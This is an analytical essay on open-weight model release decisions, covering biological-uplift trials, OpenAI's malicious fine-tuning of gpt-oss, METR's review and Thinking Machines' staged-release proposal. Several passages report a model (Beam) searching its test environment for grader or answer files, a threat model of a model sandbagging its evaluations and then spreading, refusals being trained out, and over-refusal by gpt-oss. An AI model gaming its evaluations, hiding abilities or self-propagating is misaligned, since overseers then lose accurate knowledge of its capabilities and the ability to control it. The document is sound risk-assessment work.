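One reader told Greenblatt that 0.1% seemed too low, and the other estimates support that. They also suggest that he assumes too many deaths per pandemic. Righetti's central guess for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, compared with Greenblatt's 30 million. With the 1.2-point increase in the survey, an average of about 8 million deaths per epidemic would produce Greenblatt's 100,000 a year. Righetti's figure for added deaths is about an eighth of Greenblatt's, but his 90% range for total deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so the two don't really conflict. The survey and Righetti's estimate aren't fully independent checks on Greenblatt, since Righetti worked on both.

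All this concerns amateurs, who may not be the biggest worry. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic could see and block those conversations only because Claude is a closed model.

### What trials of biological uplift have found

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths applies only if a model gives amateurs significant help, and the evidence on that differs between computer work and laboratory work. The help is large for computer work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores,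 novices with AI beat experts without it. The novices' scores were still low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives them as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. But the models often did better alone than novices did with them, so people who use them well could gain more.

The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

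This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no effect or a substantial one, but the estimate is far from Righetti's scenario, in which an extra 10% of science graduates can make influenza.

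Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many of the failures in one task began with a choice made on paper, where the models had often given bad advice. Many people had taken the result to mean that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. The task was to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, of whom 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

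Other findings from 2026 support this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from a supplier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Neither paper replaces a new laboratory trial with amateurs. The models have changed so much that we can infer little from Hong and colleagues' result about what such a trial would find.

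Open-weight models now have the knowledge that worried Greenblatt in 2025. Reflection tested Beam and twelve other open models on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All thirteen scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) caution that many such tests no longer distinguish between models, but they also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

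Reflection also gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, a difference due mostly to one Kimi user who scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

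The trial can't support that conclusion because it compared one model with another and had no group working without AI. It also left out the people described in Anthropic's warning, who have some scientific training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, such people may benefit more than complete novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That may well be right, and it is compatible with Greenblatt's estimate, since many small contributions can together cause the harm he described.

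### What Greenblatt wanted developers to do

Greenblatt thought release was probably beneficial but refused to campaign for it. He called it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and the people who died in a pandemic would not have agreed to the trade. He wrote that a company publishing such a model would be taking an aggressive step on its own authority, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

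He also advised people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against release. They would be opposing something popular that probably helped them, and he did not think setting a precedent was a good enough reason to do so. He wanted them to press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about their models' dangers.

Greenblatt thought several precautions were worth their cost whatever one's view of release:

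- Developers of open-weight models should remove dangerous virology from the training data or train the knowledge out afterwards. He guessed that this might cut the risk to a half or a third, which would leave 33,000 to 50,000 deaths a year.
- Developers of closed models should run strong safeguards, so that attackers can't get the same help there.
- Companies that make DNA to order should screen what customers ask for and check who they are. He thought this could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not once AI can help design new weapons.
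- All developers should test their models properly for this danger, and independent experts should be free to criticise the tests in public.

The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey were similarly optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. That fell to 0.4% if governments required DNA screening and AI companies had to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against misuse. The 0.4% estimate combines all these measures, so it doesn't show how far DNA screening would lower the risk if weights were open.

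### When release would become harmful

Greenblatt expected that publishing the weights of more capable models would do more harm than good. He named models that significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, and models that can copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help. His argument for release depends on publication making takeover less likely, and publishing either kind of model could make it more likely. He was less sure about models that speed up research into new biological weapons, but thought publishing those would probably be harmful too. He also opposed any release that revealed important technical advances competitors didn't already know.

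He guessed that companies would not want to publish such models anyway, but admitted that they might underestimate what they had built. A LessWrong reader thought that if open weights led to extinction, it would most likely be because a model deliberately did badly in its developer's tests, was published, and then spread on its own. Even a remote possibility of this matters, because raising the chance of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points adds as many expected deaths as Greenblatt's estimate for a year of bioterrorism.

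During Reflection's biology tests, several models speculated about how they would be graded, and Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain the grader or the expected answers. It found nothing useful, and Reflection saw no consistent link between this behaviour and the models' scores. A model that looks for the answers is also trying to pass, not to fail. The behaviour is still relevant because a model that works out how it is being tested has part of what it would need to hide an ability.

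A developer can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything. On a task that involved getting DNA orders past safety screening, Beam averaged 28%, but it averaged 52% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each problem. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as they like.

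## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the model as an attacker would use it

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it prepared to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. Developers had mostly tested the version they were about to publish, not what an attacker could turn it into. Google and Meta, for example, had reported how often their Gemma and Llama 3 models refused unsafe requests. OpenAI made its new model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could and tested the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who all worked at OpenAI, call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

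OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* notes that OpenAI did not release the training code or data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the plan in March. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that the company postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns.

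OpenAI's reasons for publishing the weights were partly commercial. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, as saying that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. At the launch, Altman added that people should be able to modify their own AI, and that he wanted the world to build on American technology "based on democratic values". He believed the release would do "far more good than bad". OpenAI examined the harm much more closely than the good. It published benchmark scores for gpt-oss, but it didn't estimate how much good the release would do compared with a hosted service.

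### What OpenAI wanted to find out

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model can reach a High level or, above that, a Critical level. A model counts as High in biology if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat than they would be without it.

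According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any area. The company then asked two more questions:

- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology?

Biology was the most pressing concern. In July 2025 OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT agent, a closed model that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology. It thought existing models were still well short of High in cybersecurity and self-improvement. It did not try to make gpt-oss better at AI research, because it doubted that a modest amount of extra training would help much.

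### The imagined attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good systems for training models, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain one substantially. Wallace and colleagues also gave the attacker OpenAI's own methods for training reasoning models, which few real attackers have.

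OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with dangerous requests. The model then refused almost none of them and kept its general ability. OpenAI next trained one version to be better at biology, with the help of web searches, and another to be better at hacking. It described this training only in outline and did not publish the modified models.

They used four main tests for biology. The table gives the percentage scores from PaperNotes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, along with OpenAI's scores for human experts.

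| Test | What the model has to do | As published | Refusals removed | Fully modified | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer questions about each stage of a biological attack | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | Recall practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 54 |
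| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 36.4 |

The published model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals, it scored three times as high as the experts. But on the two tests of laboratory mistakes, the model was still behind the experts after all the extra training, by 26 points on ProtocolQA and 11 points on TroubleshootingBench.

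The result for tacit knowledge depends on which expert score the model is compared with. The 80% in the table is what a group of experts would get by giving its most common answer to each question. OpenAI also reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the modified model scored well above that.

Most of the improvement came without the extra biology training. With only refusals removed and web browsing added, the model scored 66.9%, 75.4%, 25.6% and 24.6% on the four tests. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. The small gain from OpenAI's most specialised training makes it more believable that the company had got close to the model's limit, but it also means that an attacker with much less money could probably achieve most of the improvement.

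OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, on four further tests covering pathogens, virology and molecular biology. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model from earlier that year, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and probed them by hand. Overall, it found the modified gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

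### Hacking and repeated attempts

Wallace and colleagues ran two kinds of cybersecurity tests on gpt-oss. In the first, the model had to exploit a flaw in a program or website to recover a hidden piece of text, as players do in hacking competitions. The researchers trained it on 264 of these challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The second kind used five simulated networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry it out in several steps.

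The training barely helped. The modified model finished three points behind o3 on the professional challenges, and its lead over the unmodified version was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. It usually failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, or giving up on a promising approach and guessing.

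Attackers can also simply try again. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts, and Wallace and colleagues estimated what would happen with more. They used this formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *α* accounts for the model repeating its mistakes. If attempts are independent, *α* is 1, and a model with a 20% chance per attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. If *α* is 0.5, that chance drops to 54%, because many of the extra attempts repeat earlier failures.

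After fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source software for flaws on a private machine, where nobody else would see the failed attempts. Someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before making that many attempts.

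### How the results became a decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that, in absolute terms, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after robust fine-tuning.

OpenAI reached this conclusion largely by comparing modified gpt-oss with o3, not by measuring how much gpt-oss helped novices. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a less capable model would be below High too. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what attackers could get from a closed model by getting around its safeguards.

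The comparison was close on some tests. Wallace and colleagues put modified gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while according to the model card o3 was still the best. A one-point difference hardly matters, but the argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Greenblatt was not sure it had. After the release, he estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss-120b would look High in hindsight, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests and still thought publishing the model made people safer overall.

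To judge whether gpt-oss would advance the state of open models, OpenAI compared the modified version with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its differences from all three were within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead of them on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance what was already available.

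OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested the Chinese models without doing the same to them. With equal treatment, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less. But the comparison understated the risk from gpt-oss in another way, because it counted only test scores. Mowshowitz pointed out that gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than its competitors, and so faster and cheaper to run. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and R1 has 671 billion. If two models have the same score but many more people can afford to run one of them, that one carries more risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that such factors could matter but didn't measure them.

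The comparison with other open models also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI cited them as the evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of open models. SecureBio had found modified gpt-oss generally better than R1, so the new releases strengthened OpenAI's case, even though they did not make gpt-oss any safer.

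Both answers supported release, so OpenAI never had to say which mattered more. It did not explain whether it would have published a model that was below High but far ahead of every other open model, or one that reached High when a competitor had already published a similar model. Mowshowitz thought requiring both conditions was right, but only if failing either would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues did say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small advances can add up.

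### METR's review

Before testing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to METR (2025), OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini, a closed model. The reviewers also had a one-hour session with the researchers.

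OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR could suggest only ways to draw out more of the model's ability or additional tests. It did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review should not count as approval of the release.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts in OpenAI's earlier tests. METR therefore thought this one test might determine whether a model counted as High.

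OpenAI made several changes in response to the reviewers:

- It found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, corrected it and ran all the models again.
- It gave gpt-oss more training in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- It added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures come from scientists' own work and can't be found online. o3 fell short of the experts on this test too.
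- It reported separately how the model did when only its refusals had been removed, so that readers could tell unwillingness from lack of ability.
- It stated its assumptions about the attacker's money, skill and data.

Correcting ProtocolQA kept OpenAI from relying on inflated scores, and adding the new test made the conclusion about laboratory mistakes less dependent on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. It explained why it turned down the other three. One reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA because the test is an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. OpenAI kept the test, saying it measured something the others missed. It also declined to rerun every test with a system that chooses the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

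METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's response to its request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it made that decision through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasons for them. METR counted its recommendation as only partly addressed.

This gap matters because the same scores support different conclusions under different thresholds. Modified gpt-oss easily beat OpenAI's expert scores on the long-form questions but fell far short of them on the laboratory tests. On tacit knowledge, it beat one expert score and missed another. The model was far from High if that level requires matching experts on every test, but much closer if doing well on most of them is enough. OpenAI may have had a sensible rule, but outsiders can't check whether it followed one.

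METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. The comparison had been part of its discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria.

### Could a real attacker do better?

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why they might have underestimated the model's capabilities. Their training sets were small and had gaps. The hacking set contained no real examples of previously unknown flaws. They gave the model simple tools, whereas other researchers have got better results by dividing work among several AI agents. They also did not restore the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data.

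Wallace and colleagues did have some evidence that these gaps had not caused them to miss a large jump in capability. Three other ways of improving the hacking results added no more than four points each. Having several copies of the model vote on the answers to biology questions made no difference. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets when it first trained gpt-oss. It had not done this for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well in biology once their refusals were removed. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that an attacker might gain little by adding the biology data back. That inference is weak, because about half the material in those datasets was still there. The documents that OpenAI removed completely might have mattered more.

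Attackers also have more time than OpenAI did. They can keep the weights for years and use methods nobody had thought of in August 2025. The best reply is that the original release will matter less by then, because most attackers will prefer a newer open-weight model to an improved gpt-oss. This assumes that other developers keep publishing stronger models.

METR pointed out that a biology startup with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which an attacker could then use as a starting point. OpenAI's scenario left this case out, and OpenAI had not asked the reviewers to consider it. The omission matters especially for open weights, because one of the main reasons to publish them is to let other people build on the model and share their improvements.

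### How people received the release

Even people who disliked publishing advanced models praised the testing. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who gave the company credit for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside criticism and saying which recommendations it had rejected. Adler added that OpenAI had once promised to test all its leading models this rigorously, had not done so, and had then quietly dropped the promise. David Manheim, who researches AI risk, said OpenAI seemed to have acted as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar".

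Some users complained that gpt-oss refused too much. One couldn't get it to recognise the lyrics of a well-known song. Such refusals are a safeguard that burdens ordinary users more than attackers, who can remove it from an open-weight model.

Mowshowitz objected mainly that gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, which OpenAI usually hides, and that competitors can train their own models on that reasoning. He expected Chinese developers to do this and narrow the gap with American ones, so he thought the release was a "huge mistake" even if it added no risk of misuse. He acknowledged that developers might not bother with gpt-oss if it wasn't good enough. A year later, AISI found that open-weight models had moved closer to the best closed ones in hacking, but that does not show that gpt-oss was responsible.

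Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, took nearly the opposite view. Lambert thought the United States had been falling behind China in open models and welcomed gpt-oss as a step towards catching up. He argued that the fears OpenAI's leaders had expressed about open models in 2023 were overblown, and that OpenAI had learned from releases by Meta and Chinese companies that "there was no risk here". This goes further than OpenAI's own evidence, because Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small, partly because other companies had already published models that were almost as capable.

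Lambert also regretted that OpenAI had not released the base models, the versions not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers often prefer to work with base models and with smaller models that are easier to modify. If he is right, the release helped research less than its size and quality suggest, including the outside safety research that Greenblatt hoped open weights would support.

### Later open-weight models from OpenAI

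OpenAI has since published other open-weight models, but it has not reported another worst-case test. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss that sort text according to a policy the user supplies, for example to find posts that break a website's rules. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the company trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data and therefore judged that its earlier estimate still applied. That judgement is reasonable because an attacker could already download the original gpt-oss and would gain little from a version specialised in sorting text.

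In April 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information such as names and account numbers so that users can remove it. According to daily.dev, it has 1.5 billion parameters and labels words in a text rather than writing answers. It would make little sense to run a full test of whether such a model could help someone make biological weapons.

OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 contains no open-weight models. During that time its closed models became far more capable than o3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

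If OpenAI publishes another general-purpose model, it will find the gpt-oss argument harder to repeat. A model that could compete with the open-weight models of late 2026 would probably be well ahead of o3, so OpenAI could no longer use a comparison with o3 to show that the model was below High. It would have to compare the model directly with the thresholds that it declined to show METR.

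## Thinking Machines' Inkling: judging the model and the world it enters

OpenAI tested how much gpt-oss could help an attacker, but not how well others could defend against the attack. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, argued in July 2026 that a developer has to assess both. It had just published the weights of its first two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it explained how it made that decision and gave a rule for later models: "choose the most open option the evidence supports".

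Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Customers can fine-tune Inkling on the company's own platform, Tinker, or download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, then released them on 30 July. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes the model as performing comparably to Inkling at about a quarter of the size.

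The company published its account of the decision a day later. It had already made the two releases it was explaining, so nobody could have used the rule beforehand to predict or challenge them.

### Why the defences matter

The same model can be dangerous to publish this year and fairly safe next year, because the harm depends on what it is used against. Thinking Machines' main example is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Defenders who get such a model first can repair the flaws, but attackers who get it while most systems are still unrepaired can break into many of them at once.

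Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe, including what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. It also asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning the organisations, tools and research that would have to prevent or limit attacks. Individual organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and researchers can build AI tools that strengthen many systems at once.

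The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

### What the tests covered

Thinking Machines ran its own tests in three tracks:

- Dangerous knowledge and skills, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests asked what the models knew and whether they could put it to use in realistic settings.
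- General misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model could use tools.
- Harmful requests in text, images and sound, in 17 languages, each paired with a harmless request that looked similar.

Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for ways to make Inkling break the company's rules on misuse. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape its developers' control, such as scheming, sabotage, or recognising that it was being tested. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case abilities, following the approach OpenAI had used for gpt-oss.

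The internal test results were "in line with other open-weight models" in every track. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that Inkling was well below the leading models in the abilities relevant to loss of control. But Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that users disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

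It gave no scores for the dangerous-capability tests or the fine-tuning study. Its published safety scores come from two refusal tests. FORTRESS mixes harmful requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that resemble them, and StrongREJECT uses plainly harmful requests. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
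| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open) | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

At launch, Thinking Machines' *Inkling* reported that the model had the strongest built-in safeguards on FORTRESS of any open-weight model in its comparison. Its lead over Nemotron was 0.4 points, and the comparison left out MiniMax M2.7. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later, included MiniMax M2.7, which scored 8 points higher than Inkling but did worse on the harmless requests. The models score nearly the same on StrongREJECT.

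Refusal scores are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can train the refusals out. Thinking Machines acknowledges this, citing research in which suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity removed its refusals. But the company published no numbers for the tests that matter most for open weights, whereas Wallace and colleagues published their scores and kept only OpenAI's thresholds secret.

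Inkling's benchmark scores give the company's conclusion some indirect support. It scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 82.7% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% against GLM-5.2's 40.1%. A model that far behind in general ability probably isn't much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. It could still be unusually good in one narrow field, and only the unpublished tests could rule that out.

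Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that Inkling's model card was much shorter than those American AI companies usually publish. Its safety section has four paragraphs, which the card for Inkling-Small repeats almost word for word. To address the remaining risk from disguised requests, both cards recommend filters such as Meta's Llama Guard. This is sensible advice for a business building a chatbot, but someone who wants a harmful answer will not install the filter.

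### "Important but not sufficient"

Thinking Machines wrote that showing a model does not advance the "dangerous-capability frontier" is "important but not sufficient". The frontier is the most that existing models can do. A new model may stay below it and still increase harm if it lets more people use abilities that were previously hard to use. Mowshowitz had made the same criticism of OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines said it considered three features of Inkling that could have this effect.

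The first was its ability to handle images and sound. A novice who can't describe what went wrong in an experiment might be able to photograph it. On one audio test, Audio MC, Inkling scored 56.6%, against 24.3% for the best of the other open models in the company's comparison. So the claim of "no worse than existing open models" most needed separate evidence for this feature. The company tested whether Inkling behaved safely when harmful requests came as pictures or speech, but did not report whether pictures or speech made harmful work easier.

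Customisation was another. As a demonstration, the company had Inkling fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker and checked the result in about 27 minutes. The example is harmless, but it suggests that users may soon need to know little about training to change a model. When the company released Inkling's weights, it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safe behaviour.

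The company also considered how easily people could get and run the model. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 processors. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes, which fits on one. Far more people can afford to run the smaller model, yet the two model cards state their conclusion in the same words. Here, however, the comparison with existing models supports the company's case. DeepSeek V4 Flash was about the same size as Inkling-Small and had the same score on an index of general ability, so Inkling-Small gave people little that they did not already have.

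These checks improve on comparing test scores alone. But the company still compared Inkling only with other open-weight models, and it did not set a level of danger above which it would withhold a model regardless of what its competitors had published.

### Widening access in stages

For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually and use what it learns at each stage to decide on the next.

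| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Send requests to the model | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune it on the company's servers | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine its internal workings | Study how it fails and what it could do at worst |
| The public | Use it while the company monitors | Show what kinds of misuse to prepare for |
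| Anyone | Download the weights | Full control over the model |

Anthropic had used the first of these with Mythos, when it gave selected organisations a chance to secure their software. As an example of the second, the company cites the team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws and used it to win a US government contest in automated cyber defence.

The company keeps control of the model until the last stage. It says that hosted fine-tuning "still captures most of the benefits of openness", a significant concession from a developer that publishes weights. If a hosted service provides 80% of the benefit, for example, only the other 20% can justify the extra risk of publishing. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to rate hosted fine-tuning highly because it runs such a service, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

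Supporters of open weights can answer that the missing part is the most valuable, because users of a hosted model still depend on its provider and vetted researchers still need the company's permission. The company's own examples support them. It says that we know how shallow refusals are "only because researchers could study open weights directly". Some of that research might never have happened if each team had first needed to persuade a developer to give it access. The supporters' argument is stronger when a developer vets researchers slowly or excludes its critics than when it grants access generously.

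### What would count as evidence

Thinking Machines based its conclusion about Inkling on tests of the models, which did not measure how fast organisations repair flaws or how often they catch an attack. This is defensible for a model that adds no material risk, because attackers already have what they need and better defences would not change how much risk the model adds. But it means the company tried only the half of its proposal that concerns the model, and did not assess the world the model enters.

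A developer would need to measure the defences to test the other half. If its model is good at hacking, the developer could give defenders early access, count the serious flaws they find, and wait until most affected computers are patched. It could also hire testers to attack well-protected networks with the model and record how often the defenders notice. For biological weapons, it could check how many DNA suppliers screen their orders and whether disguised orders get through. Most of these measurements would need help from governments or other companies, and the results would differ by field.

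Misuse during the monitored stage would be a poor guide to misuse after release. The most careful attackers have good reason to wait for the weights, which they can use without being watched. A month with little sign of misuse on a hosted service would therefore offer little reassurance, just as OpenAI's failure to find strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse did.

Thinking Machines listed how to measure readiness among the questions it had yet to answer, along with what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, and which changes should pause a release. It called its post "not a complete release standard" and promised a fuller framework with stop conditions. Outsiders test the models, but for now the company judges the evidence itself and describes "deciding carefully what to release" as its own part of the work.

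### Whether the rule can lead to a refusal

Thinking Machines says its release stages do not automatically end with published weights, and that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish. But the company also says a withheld model may become less risky as defences improve, and it doesn't name any result that would keep a model closed.

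The decision depends largely on what it means for evidence to "support" an option. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was consistent with AI giving novices either no help or a good deal of it. Two developers following the rule could disagree about whether such a result supports publication. One could say that it does because the trial found no clear danger, and the other that it doesn't because the trial failed to show safety.

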